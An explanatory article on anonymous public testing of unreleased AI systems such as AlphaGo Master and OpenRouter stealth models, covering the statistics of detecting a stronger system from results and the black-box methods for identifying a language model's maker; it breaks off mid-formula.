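# Anonymous public testing of unreleased AI systems, and whether outsiders could tell

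## What an anonymous public test is and what outsiders can learn from it

In an anonymous public test, members of the public use an unreleased AI system without being told which system it is or who made it. Developers have run such tests for about a decade. Around New Year 2017, DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, let a new version of its Go program AlphaGo play leading professionals online under the account names Master and Magister. In 2019 DeepMind entered AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, in the game's ordinary ranked matches. In April 2024 a chatbot called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models (programs that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT). Since 2025 many more language models have appeared under invented names like Quasar Alpha and Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests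 to the model they choose.

Some of these tests end in attribution, meaning that the developer publicly confirms the anonymous system is its own. In others, the platform takes the model down and the public never learns what it was. Before a test ends, outsiders can use the records the platform publishes and whatever they can learn by playing against the system or asking it questions. Both vary considerably from one platform to another.

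### Four forms of test

DeepMind's Go games are the clearest example of an anonymous public test. DeepMind opened accounts on two Go servers, Tygem and Fox, and started to play without an announcement. Go servers match players over the internet and keep the results. On Fox, a player's rank depends on wins and losses over a set number of recent ranked games. In *Fox Go Server*, a forum thread from some time after the AlphaGo games, Spight, Uberdude and BlindGroup discussed the details. One player needed 12 wins to rise one rank and 16 to rise two, and would drop a rank after 13 losses. Because rank moves in whole steps, it is a rough measure of an unknown player who beats everybody, and the list of opponents is better evidence. Fox shows the real name and rank of many professionals, marks national and international champions with a crown, and lets users look through another player's games.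 People who followed an unknown account could therefore see which players it had beaten, and they already knew how good those players were. They could not tell for certain from this record whether a person or a program chose the moves.

DeepMind announced its public test of AlphaStar beforehand and hid only which matches the program played. The test used StarCraft II's "ladder" of ranked games, which pairs players of similar matchmaking rating (MMR), a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. In July 2019 the game's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment, invited players in Europe to volunteer by clicking a button. According to Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, the ladder would pair volunteers with AlphaStar by the normal rules, the results would count towards their MMR, and Blizzard would not reveal when or how often the program played. Volunteers knew the system's name and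 maker, so the test fits the definition a little loosely, but they did not know whether AlphaStar was their opponent in any given game. Afterwards they had a change in rating and a replay, which is a recording of the game. DeepMind promised to publish AlphaStar's replays later, with a scientific paper. It also planned to enter several experimental versions, so even players who recognised the program and compared experiences might have faced different versions.

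The paper *Chatbot Arena* describes the site of the same name, where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, and it identifies an unreleased model only by a codename. It turns the votes into scores and publishes a leaderboard. The scores work much like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the share of games each should expect to win.

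LMSYS (2024), the research group that first ran the site, counted a model as unreleased if its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were not open and no public service offered it. Such a model stayed on the site under an anonymous label until its rating settled or the provider withdrew it. LMSYS then privately gave the provider the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and took the model down. The site, now called Arena, has kept most of this procedure. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the April 2026 version of its rules, requires at least 1,000 votes before a rating counts as stable and at least one publicly available model in every pairing.

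Outsiders can get a good informal sense of the anonymous model's strength because it always appears beside a publicly identified model, but the rating from the votes goes to the developer, not to them. LMSYS promised to release about a fifth of its voting data from time to time, with any model that had never reached the leaderboard labelled "anonymous". If the provider later releases the model, Arena publishes a score, which it marks as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Providers may also test several variants of a model before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site, criticised this practice as an advantage for a few favoured companies, while Arena defended it as open to all.

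OpenRouter gives users one connection to more than 300 models from over 60 providers (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, *State of AI*, 2025). The user picks a model for each request, and OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the provider, the speed of the reply and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). The public sees a small part of this data. OpenRouter ranks models by the tokens they have processed over the past day, week and month, not by user votes. In late October 2026, the third most used model of the month was Space Bunny Alpha, with 46.9 trillion tokens, and its author was listed only as "stealth".

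A codenamed model is an unreleased model offered to the public under an invented name. OpenRouter calls these "stealth models". Its *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, last updated in September 2026, gives users free access to them for a limited time in exchange for the users' prompts and the models' answers, and allows OpenRouter to withhold the provider's name if the provider asks. A typical entry on OpenRouter's *Stealth* page is Crouton Alpha, added on 3 November 2026. The entry describes a lightweight model for coding and document work that can take in about a million tokens at once, and attributes it to a third party that "has chosen to remain anonymous during this preview".

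OpenRouter gives outsiders more control than a voting site does. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor usually has to wait for the anonymous model to come up by chance. An OpenRouter user can call it by its codename, send the same prompt a hundred times, run a standard benchmark, or measure how many tokens the model splits a given sentence into.

### Why developers withhold the name

The most common reason given for testing anonymously is that people behave differently when they know what they are dealing with. Blizzard explained that DeepMind wanted to see AlphaStar against players' usual mix of strategies, under the same conditions from match to match, and Vice added that players might otherwise tailor their play to the program. DeepMind told Scientific American that it wanted something like a blind experiment. *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017), in American Go E-Journal, reprinted a less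 specific explanation of the Go games from DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who said the company wanted to check that the new version was working as well as it hoped. With language models, people who know that an answer comes from a famous company may rate it higher or lower for that reason. A news report carried by LexisNexis describes stealth launches as an industry-wide way of getting unbiased feedback. Developers also want the data. OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025) introduced Quasar Alpha, the first unreleased model that OpenRouter opened to all its users, asked for comments to help the laboratory improve it, and warned that OpenRouter would log every prompt. Load testing and publicity may also be motives, but they are easier to infer than to find in anyone's statement. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the coding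 tool OpenCode advertised a week of nearly unlimited free use of Ox Alpha and said that the provider could handle 100 trillion tokens a day. That much traffic would be a demanding test of any provider's servers. Ox Alpha also drew praise from Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and a round of press stories about who had made it, which is more attention than most new models get.

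### Is it new, how strong is it, and who made it

People who come across an anonymous system tend to ask what it is. That question combines whether something new is present, how strong it is and who made it, and the evidence for each is different. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, kept the three apart in *My notes on gpt2-chatbot* (Willison, 2024), written on 29 April 2024, when the model was first drawing attention. He recorded a new and undocumented model, which he could see in the site's menu. Based on some prompts of his own and other people's impressions, he judged it comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and in some cases better. His best guess was that it was a preview of a coming OpenAI release.

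Outsiders can easily tell when something new is present on Chatbot Arena or OpenRouter, where a new name appears in a list, but it is hard to tell on a game server, where a program's account looks like any other. A new name may only stand for a minor update, or for a cheaper model that does the same work as an old one. A capability jump, meaning a gain in performance clearly larger than the gap between the best systems or players already known, would be a more interesting discovery, but an outsider has to measure strength to find one.

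To measure a system's strength, outsiders need enough comparisons with something of known strength. The Go server provides opponents with established reputations, and the StarCraft ladder provides opponents with numerical ratings. Chatbot Arena provides side-by-side answers but withholds the vote totals. On OpenRouter, outsiders have to run their own tests. Its usage figures are a poor substitute. OpenRouter itself warns that they show how much people use a model, not which model is best, and that models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Stealth models are also free, so outsiders can't tell from the usage table whether a model climbed because it is good or because it is free. The impressions that users post online are skewed because people are more likely to post a startling answer than a dull one.

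Fingerprinting means identifying a model from regularities in its output or behaviour. To show who made a system, those regularities must be present in one developer's systems and absent from others'. A tester who uses the name unclecode sent nine technical probes to Ox Alpha and compared the replies with those of known models. Six of the nine matched GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), SiliconANGLE reported. The six included all four probes of the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and no other laboratory's best candidate matched more than two of those four. Developers often reuse a tokenizer across a family of models, so this was good evidence, though not proof, that the two models were related. Unclecode wrote that matching fingerprints establish shared infrastructure and not identity, since a laboratory can run two different models on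 the same equipment. Meanwhile, a competing analysis of Ox Alpha's tokenizer pointed to Microsoft, Constantin reported. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3-Flash and confirmed that Ox Alpha had been this model, according to TechNode. Until then, an onlooker without the skill to repeat the measurements had little basis for choosing between the two analyses.

Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others. AlphaStar's volunteers knew from the start who had made the program, but not how well it would do on the ladder. Master's opponents could learn from losing to the account how strong it was, but not whose it was.

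### Four dates and two periods

Four dates mark the course of an anonymous public test: when the developer reaches the capability internally, when the system first appears in public, when an outsider first publishes a well-founded suspicion about what it is, and when the developer says the system is its own.

Of these, the date of the suspicion needs the most care, because if enough people guess, somebody will name the right company on the first day. A suspicion is well-founded if the outsider gives evidence that other people can check and the later attribution confirms the claim. This standard excludes lucky guesses, which lack evidence, and the tokenizer analysis that pointed to Microsoft, which was wrong. Nobody can apply it until the test is over. Two days after Ox Alpha appeared, Constantin found that confidence in every theory about it was falling, even though the leading theory correctly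 named Z.ai.

The internal period is how long the developer had the capability before the system first appeared in public. Outsiders usually learn its length only if the developer tells them. AlphaStar beat two professional players in private matches in December 2018, and DeepMind kept the victories secret until 24 January 2019, according to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. Outsiders can work out that gap of some weeks because DeepMind announced the matches, but they could not have worked it out from the ladder.

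The anonymity period runs from a model's first public appearance to its attribution, and outsiders can usually calculate it from those two dates. Quasar Alpha appeared on 3 April 2025 and stayed anonymous for eleven days, until OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) identified it as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 14 April. Pony Alpha, a Z.ai model that appeared in February 2026, stayed anonymous for five days. Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026 and stayed anonymous for six days, if the release date on OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page for GLM-5.3-Flash counts as the date of attribution.

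Watching a platform can shorten the anonymity period but not the internal period, which is over before there is anything to watch. A Go server has no record of a player before its first game, and OpenRouter has no traffic for a model it does not yet offer. Once the test begins, better observation can help outsiders reach a well-founded suspicion sooner. The developer still decides when to confirm, but it has less to gain from silence once outsiders have convincingly identified the system. Even if the developer says nothing, outsiders spend fewer days without good grounds for naming the system. Shortening the internal period would need information from inside the company, whether the developer volunteers it, an employee leaks it or a law requires it.

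## How many results it takes to detect a stronger system

A rating formula estimates a system's strength from its wins and losses, or from the votes for and against it. The estimate's reliability depends mostly on how many results there are and how lopsided they are.

### From results to ratings

In the Elo system, if player A has rating a and player B has rating b, A should expect this share of the points:

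E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

Here E is A's expected share of the points, with a draw worth half a point, and the 400 sets the scale. Players with equal ratings should each expect 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives about 91%, or odds of ten to one. Conversely, a player who wins a share p of the games leads by 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points.

Voting leaderboards fit the Bradley–Terry model, which has almost the same form. In *Chatbot Arena*, the probability that a voter prefers one language model to another is

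P = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

where x is the first model's score, y is the second model's score and e is the constant 2.718. Multiplying a difference in these scores by about 174 converts it to Elo points. The two systems differ in how they arrive at the numbers. Classic Elo adjusts both ratings after every game, which suits people, whose strength changes, but makes the result depend on the order of the games. Bradley–Terry looks at the whole record at once and finds the scores that make it most probable. That suits a language model that stays the same from one vote to the next. LMSYS started with Elo and had moved to Bradley–Terry by December 2023, because it gave more stable ratings.

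Suppose model A gets 64% of the votes against B, and B gets 64% against C. The odds in each case are 16 to 9. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so A should beat C by about 3.2 to 1, or 76% of the time, even if no visitor has compared the two. This is why an anonymous model can get a rating after being compared with only some of the others.

### Sixty wins in a row

AlphaGo Master won all sixty of its anonymous online games. A 100% win rate converts to an infinite Elo lead, so a more useful figure is the lowest true win rate that would still make this record plausible. If Master wins each game independently with probability p, it wins all sixty with probability p^60. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 0.05^(1/60), or about 95.1%. This is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the win rate, and it corresponds to a lead of about 516 Elo points over the opponents Master met.

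The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work here because the estimated standard error at 100% is zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which is more reliable near 0% and 100%. Its lower limit for sixty wins out of sixty is 94.0%, or about 477 points, so the choice among methods other than the textbook one matters little.

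| Consecutive wins | Lower bound on win rate | Lead in Elo points | Chance of the streak for a player 200 points above the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% | 183 | 1 in 16 |
| 20 | 86.1% | 317 | 1 in 240 |
| 40 | 92.8% | 444 | 1 in 59,000 |
| 60 | 95.1% | 516 | 1 in 14 million |

Doubling the streak raises the bound by only 120 to 135 points, and it would take about 950 straight wins to establish a lead of 1,000. Master's real lead was probably around that size. Google DeepMind (2017) later rated it at about 4,800, compared with 3,700 for the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Truth From Zero* (2017) rated a later version, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best human. If both figures are on the same scale, Master was about 1,100 points ahead of the best human, roughly twice the lead its record could prove.

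By about the twentieth game, outsiders had good reason to suspect that Master was an AI, even without knowing its exact lead. The last column of the table covers the rival explanation that the account belonged to an unknown human 200 points stronger than the field. Such a player would win twenty games in a row about 0.4% of the time. Master's opponents included leading professionals, so a human that far above them would have been astonishing anyway.

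These figures assume that the games were independent and the opponents representative, and neither is quite true of an online account. An account that can decline games can avoid difficult opponents, and if one opponent finds a weakness and others copy it, losses will come in clusters. People also make more mistakes when they have only seconds for a move, so a lead measured in fast online games may shrink in slow ones. These effects would have to be considerable to erase a large lead, but 516 is a bound only for fast games against the people who actually played.

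### Why an improbable streak is not proof

The 0.4% is the chance that a human player would produce the streak. Reading it as the chance that a player with such a streak is human is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. In a well-known example from November 2023, the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly cast doubt on a run of fast online games in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points out of 46. Chess.com produced nearly two thousand reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating, according to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026). Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, estimated a 99.6% probability that he had not cheated. They started from how likely a player of his standing was to cheat, which Kramnik's argument left out.

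The same reasoning applies to an unknown Go account. Suppose that one strong new account in 10,000 belongs to a program that almost never loses, and that the rest belong to humans 200 points above the field. After twenty straight wins, the probability that the account is a program is only 2.4%. After forty it is 86%, and after sixty 99.9%. The assumption greatly overstates the humans' strength, since hardly any human is 200 points better than leading professionals, so a realistic calculation would reach high confidence sooner. But the result still depends heavily on the starting estimate of one in 10,000, which reasonable people could dispute.

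Another difficulty is that people check the record repeatedly and stop when it looks striking. Khosravi and Huo (*Rank Confidence Sequences*, 2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods designed to produce a false result 5% of the time produced at least one in 30% to 51% of the runs. Their remedy is designed for benchmark scores and does not cover head-to-head votes, but its underlying idea of an imaginary bettor works well for a streak.

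The bettor starts with £1 and, before each game, bets everything on the account to win, at odds that would be fair if its owner were a human 200 points above the field. Each win multiplies the money by about 1.32. If the owner really is such a human, the chance that the bettor ever reaches £20 is at most one in twenty, however often anyone checks. Eleven straight wins are enough to reach £20. Someone watching 1,000 accounts at once should require a thousand times as much, £20,000, which takes 37 straight wins. Master's record passes this stricter test with 23 games to spare. The guarantee holds only if the count begins at a point fixed in advance, such as an account's first game, rather than at the start of a streak someone noticed.

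*Chess Signatures of Play* applied a more elaborate test of this family to simulated players of Nakamura's strength, and it raised no false alarms in 400 runs of 46 games. Maharaj and colleagues rejected Nakamura's defence that Kramnik had cherry-picked the run. They argued that only the probability of the observed results should count, not the number of streaks searched. Their approach therefore relies on the rarity of cheating to limit suspicion. Outsiders who can't agree on how rare anonymous programs are will find the bettor's rule easier to use.

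### A mixed record against rated opponents

Ninety games were enough to show that AlphaStar's final version was better than the opponents it met, but they left the size of its lead very uncertain. A poster in the forum thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019) pointed out that it won 25 of 30 games as Protoss but only 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg (the three races a StarCraft player can choose). That makes 61 wins in 90 games, or 67.8%. The textbook 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 58% to 77%, which puts AlphaStar between 57 and 214 Elo points above its opponents. The Wilson interval gives 53 to 205 points.

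Thirty games with each race are too few to reliably detect a small advantage. A player exactly as good as the opposition would win 18 or more out of 30 about 18% of the time, so the Terran and Zerg results are consistent with even play. Passing a one-sided 5% test would have taken 20 wins. The 25 Protoss wins are strong evidence of an advantage, since an even player would do that well in only about one in 6,000 sets of 30 games.

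The ladder pairs players of similar MMR, which pushes everyone's win rate towards 50%, so most of the information is in who the opponents were. A player who wins half their games against grandmasters is playing at grandmaster level. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, used the opponents' known ratings to estimate AlphaStar's. Blizzard's model puts the probability of a win at Φ(d / 568), where d is the player's MMR minus the opponent's and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The researchers looked for the AlphaStar rating that made its wins and losses most probable under this model. To check the method, they applied it to the last 200 matches of the professional player Dario Wünsch and got 6,334, compared with the average rating of 6,336 that the game had reported for him.

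A 100-point lead in MMR gives a 57% chance of winning, against 64% for the same lead in Elo, so AlphaStar's 67.8% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 260 MMR. AlphaStar's estimated rating as Terran was 6,048. It won 18 of its 30 games as Terran, which would put its opponents at about 5,900 if they all had the same rating. The Wilson interval for 18 wins in 30 games runs from 42% to 75%, so Terran AlphaStar could have been anywhere from 110 points weaker than these opponents to 390 points stronger. Even at the low end, its rating would be about 5,800, over 2,000 points above an early version of AlphaStar that was already better than 84% of human players. An outsider with the same thirty results and the opponents' ratings could have been confident that the player was very strong, but not that it was stronger than its opponents.

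### How many votes a small lead takes

Leads among the best language models are often much smaller than Master's. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for the number of decisive votes, meaning votes that name a winner:

n ≈ (1.96 + z)² / (4δ²)

Here δ is how far the better model's true vote share exceeds one half. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real lead. For 80% power, z is 0.84.

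A lead of 57 Elo points, the low end of AlphaStar's range, means winning 58.1% of decisive votes. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 300 decisive votes. A 20-point lead means winning 52.9% and takes about 2,400. For 90% power, the numbers rise to roughly 400 and 3,200. Because δ is squared, halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each, and found that the median pair was so unequal that 26 votes would have been enough. But the six pairs with margins of ten percentage points or less typically needed about 500.

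In about a third of Arena votes, the voter calls a tie or rates both answers as bad. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 35% for unrelated models, so it takes about 460 votes to get 300 decisive ones. Arena's scores count a tie as half a win for each side, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). A 57-point lead on its leaderboard therefore means winning about 62.5% of decisive votes, a larger majority than the same lead would imply if ties were left out, and about 190 votes in all would be enough to detect it.

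Comparing a model with its own predecessor can take fewer votes. Bakshi and colleagues tested Bradley–Terry on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it underestimates how one-sided votes between closely related models are. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the logarithm of the odds was 1.37 times what the scores predicted. Such models differ in only a few details, so voters who see any difference tend to agree about it. With that multiplier, it would take about 160 decisive votes to detect a 57-point lead over an older version. Closely related models also tie more often, in 44% of votes, which partly offsets the reduction in votes needed.

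### What one visitor sees and what the platform sees

Ordinary visitors cast far too few votes to reach these numbers. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, an average of fewer than three each. On *3D Arena* (2025), a similar site for computer-generated 3D objects, the median user cast eight. If a site offers fifty models and draws pairs at random, a visitor needs about 200 votes to meet a particular model eight times. Chatbot Arena favours pairs where another vote would reduce uncertainty most, which helps new models appear more often, but not often enough for one visitor to reach the numbers needed.

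Suppose a visitor collects eight decisive votes on an anonymous model. If the model were no better than its rivals, it would win at least seven of them 3.5% of the time, so that result would be mildly surprising. A model with a 57-point lead would win at least seven only 9% of the time. The lead would have to be about 370 points for the chance to reach 80%.

The platform had collected an average of 8,000 votes per model by January 2024. Against evenly matched opponents with known ratings, 1,000 decisive votes determine a model's rating to within about 22 points either way, and 8,000 determine it to within about 8. The site's staff and the developer that receives the rating can therefore clearly see a lead that no visitor could notice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* pointed out that the developer may also see every prompt sent to its model if it serves the model itself.

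Visitors could in principle pool their votes. Willison described lots of people informally testing gpt2-chatbot, and forty of them with eight decisive votes each would together have had enough to detect a 57-point lead. Pooling only works if they report every comparison. If 1,000 visitors each cast eight decisive votes on a model that is no better than its rivals, about 35 of them will see it win seven or more, and those visitors are the most likely to post about it. If visitors agreed in advance to tally their votes, the result would be much better evidence than a thread of impressive answers, even if fewer people took part.

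### When votes mislead

The sample sizes above treat each vote as independent. Lee found almost no correlation among votes on the same prompt, but Arena users rarely repeat a prompt, so this check could not reveal correlation from other sources, such as one person voting many times. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) noted that some releases of Arena's data omit voters' identities. Outsiders can't check those releases for correlation among one person's votes, though Arena can compare votes by internet address. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes up to August 2024 varied 1.71 times as much as independent votes should, and votes from 2025 varied 1.13 times as much. Flaws in the Bradley–Terry model may explain part of this excess. If correlated votes explained all of it, the older figure would raise the number of decisive votes needed to detect a 57-point lead from 300 to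 about 510.

Small correlations between votes matter most when the lead is small. By Lee's formula, if every pair of votes had a correlation of 0.001, the 300 votes needed would rise to about 430. A 20-point lead, which takes 2,400 votes to detect without correlation, could not be detected with any number of votes, because each extra vote would add too little new information. This is a worst case, since real correlation is mostly confined to small groups of votes.

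More votes do not help if voters respond to something other than capability. People prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, so Arena estimates the effect of style and removes it. Its leaderboard has shown the adjusted scores by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). A visitor comparing two answers by eye cannot make that correction. An anonymous model could win 58% of the votes because it writes tidy bullet points, and an outsider might mistake that for a jump in capability.

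Voters' standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models whose versions never changed. In fourteen model pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Returning voters became harsher, so newcomers were not the only cause. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Outsiders can therefore trust side-by-side comparisons more than remarks that a new model is good or disappointing, particularly if the remarks are months apart.

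First place on a leaderboard is weaker evidence of a capability jump than it looks. Huang and colleagues showed that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. They deliberately chose the most influential votes, so their result doesn't show how often chance would reverse the order. A wide gap is also much harder to overturn than a narrow one. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best gains some points by luck. The size of the lead and the number of votes behind it are therefore more useful than the rank for judging whether a capability jump has occurred.

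## Experiments on identifying a language model from its answers

Votes and win rates measure only a model's strength, so outsiders who want to know who made an anonymous language model have to study its answers. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes white-box fingerprinting, which uses a model's weights or internal activity, from black-box fingerprinting, which uses only questions and answers. People testing an anonymous model are limited to black-box methods, and they can't count on a watermark, a signal that a developer builds into a model's output, because a developer that wants to stay anonymous has no reason to tell anyone how to read it.

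Several black-box methods pick the right model out of dozens more than 90% of the time. Nearly all of these results come from closed-set identification, in which the right model is on the researchers' list of candidates. An unreleased model isn't on any such list, so identifying it is an open-set problem, in which "none of these" has to be a possible answer. Outsiders can realistically hope to learn the model's family, such as GPT or Qwen, but not its version.

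### Asking the model who made it

The simplest method is to ask the model what it is. This takes one message, so it works on Chatbot Arena as well as on OpenRouter. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tried five such questions on models from Chatbot Arena, 1,000 times each, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the name of the model or its maker. "Who are you?" worked best, and the seven models in the published results answered it correctly 92% to 100% of the time. The wording mattered a great deal. When asked how they would define their role as an AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its name every time and GPT-4o mini never did. Most models gave only a family name, such as Llama, not the version.

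*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports much worse results from a wider range of models, many of them small and open. Few of the 42 models gave their own name, and only one gave its exact version. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and SOLAR, from the Korean company Upstage, answered that it was GPT-3. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind as its maker. Of the fourteen models that *LLMmap* lists as giving wrong answers, eight named OpenAI or one of its products at least some of the time.

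Models usually misidentify themselves because of their training. Developers often train models on text generated by other models, and that text contains sentences like "I am ChatGPT". Further training can also change a correct answer into a wrong one. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B correctly named Meta as its developer, but a version that other developers had trained on medical text called itself an assistant developed by OpenAI. The operator can also put a false name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

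An anonymous model's answer that it is ChatGPT is weak evidence that OpenAI made it, because many other companies' models have given the same answer. A less commonly copied name is better evidence. Self-description can still be useful when researchers have little other evidence, and an audit of Chatbot Arena used it to identify 64 private models.

### Classifying the wording

Language models have habits of wording that a computer can learn to recognize. GPT-4o often began answers with "certainly", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often wrote "according to the text". To identify a model by such habits, researchers collect every candidate's answers to the same prompts, label each answer with the model that wrote it, and train a classifier to predict the label. They then test the classifier on answers left out of the training data.

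In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written an answer. They collected 11,000 answers from each model and kept 1,000 of each for the test. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then retrained it on altered answers to find out what it relied on. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the words of each answer were in random order, 73.1% when the text was blanked out to leave only formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points, and 39.1% when the letters were shuffled. Most of the evidence was therefore in the choice of words. Related models were much harder to tell apart. A classifier for four sizes of Qwen2.5 was right only 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

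A much simpler classifier works almost as well if it has to recognise only one model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* used 22 models from Chatbot Arena and trained a separate classifier for each prompt and each target model, using only word counts. On English prompts, these classifiers were right 92% to 96% of the time, compared with 67% to 78% for classifiers that used only the length of the answer. Accuracy was higher on prompts in mathematics or in languages such as Chinese, and with the best prompts it passed 95% for most models.

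Half of the answers in that test came from the target, but a visitor to Chatbot Arena would see the target far less often. The site had more than 190 models by January 2025, according to Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. If it drew them evenly, about one answer in 190 would come from any particular model. If a classifier missed 5% of the target's answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the other models' answers, only about 9% of the answers it flagged would be the target's. Min and colleagues instead trained a classifier to choose among all the models.

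The most elaborate version of this method trains on imitations. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a small model to copy the target's answers, then blended the copy's weights with those of the original small model to get imitations of varying quality. They trained a detector to score the target's answers above the imitations, and the imitations above other models' answers. In the test, the detector had to pick the target's answer from two answers to the same prompt, so guessing would be right half the time. On prompts from Chatbot Arena, it picked out GPT-4o in 90.8% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 94.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 100%. A method based on word counts was right in 70.9%, 85.1% and 88.7% of pairs, respectively.

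Some pairs of models were harder to tell apart than these averages suggest. Cho and Kim's detector could tell GPT-4o from the smaller GPT-4o mini only 74% of the time, and it did no better at telling GPT-4o from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from a different company. In a separate test among highly rated models, it told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from Z.ai's GLM-4.6 only 58% of the time. Two models that write alike may therefore come from different companies.

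Classifying the wording takes only one answer from the anonymous model, so the method suits Chatbot Arena. But it also requires many labelled answers from every candidate model. The word-count experiment used 50 per prompt, and Sun and colleagues used 10,000 per model. Outsiders have no labelled answers from an unreleased model.

### Sending chosen questions

A tester can learn more from each answer by asking questions that models answer differently. Pasquini and colleagues chose eight questions from about 50, each time adding the one that raised accuracy most. One question is how large the model's training data is. Most models can't answer correctly, but a model that keeps inventing a similar answer is easy to recognise. Another question is how to build a bomb, which is useful because each model words its refusal differently. They also included a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish,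 because the language of the reply helps identify the model.

The researchers tested 42 models in simulated applications with different system prompts and degrees of randomness. None of the system prompts used in the test had appeared in the classifier's training data. The classifier identified the model correctly 95.3% of the time with all eight questions, and about 90% of the time with the first three. It did worst on Meta's Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with Smaug, a version that another company had trained further.

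The method needs several answers from the same anonymous model, which are easy to get on OpenRouter. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor could ask all eight questions in one conversation before voting, but earlier answers might influence later ones, which the experiment did not account for. The 42 models date from 2024 or earlier, so a tester today would have to collect new answers and retrain the classifier.

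### Counting one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, thirty times each. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o's answers were split among 42, 37 and 57. Repeating the question shows how likely a model is to begin its reply with each token, and these probabilities differ between models.

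In July 2026 Bruckner put ten such tasks, in four languages, to 165 models on OpenRouter. The whole collection of 326,047 answers cost about $34. Bruckner compared the answers of two models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

Here p and q are the shares of each model's replies that give a particular answer, m is their average, and the sum runs over all the answers. The result is 0 if the models give the same answers equally often and 1 if they have no answer in common. It is 0.31 if one model always says 42 and the other says 42 half the time and 47 half the time. The distance between two models is the average over all forty combinations of task and language. Typically, two halves of the same model's answers were 0.14 apart, and different models' answers were 0.46 apart. Answers from the same model served by two different companies were 0.23 apart,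 so differences between servers make a model harder to identify, but usually not impossible.

Bruckner then removed one model at a time from the list and assigned it to the family of its nearest neighbour among those that remained. The method was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Every model it assigned to Z.ai's GLM family belonged there, but only 43% of those it assigned to Google's Gemini family did.

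A second test checked whether a service provides the model it advertises. The test's equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. The test is useful for checking a single claim, but an anonymous model comes with no such claim. A tester who compared the anonymous model with all 165 models at that threshold would expect about twelve false matches.

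Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used a similar idea to name the exact model. The 96 questions are nearly all of the form "Name a color" or "Name a smell", and the list has 94 models. Each model gets a score for how well its earlier answers predict the new ones:

score = Σ log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

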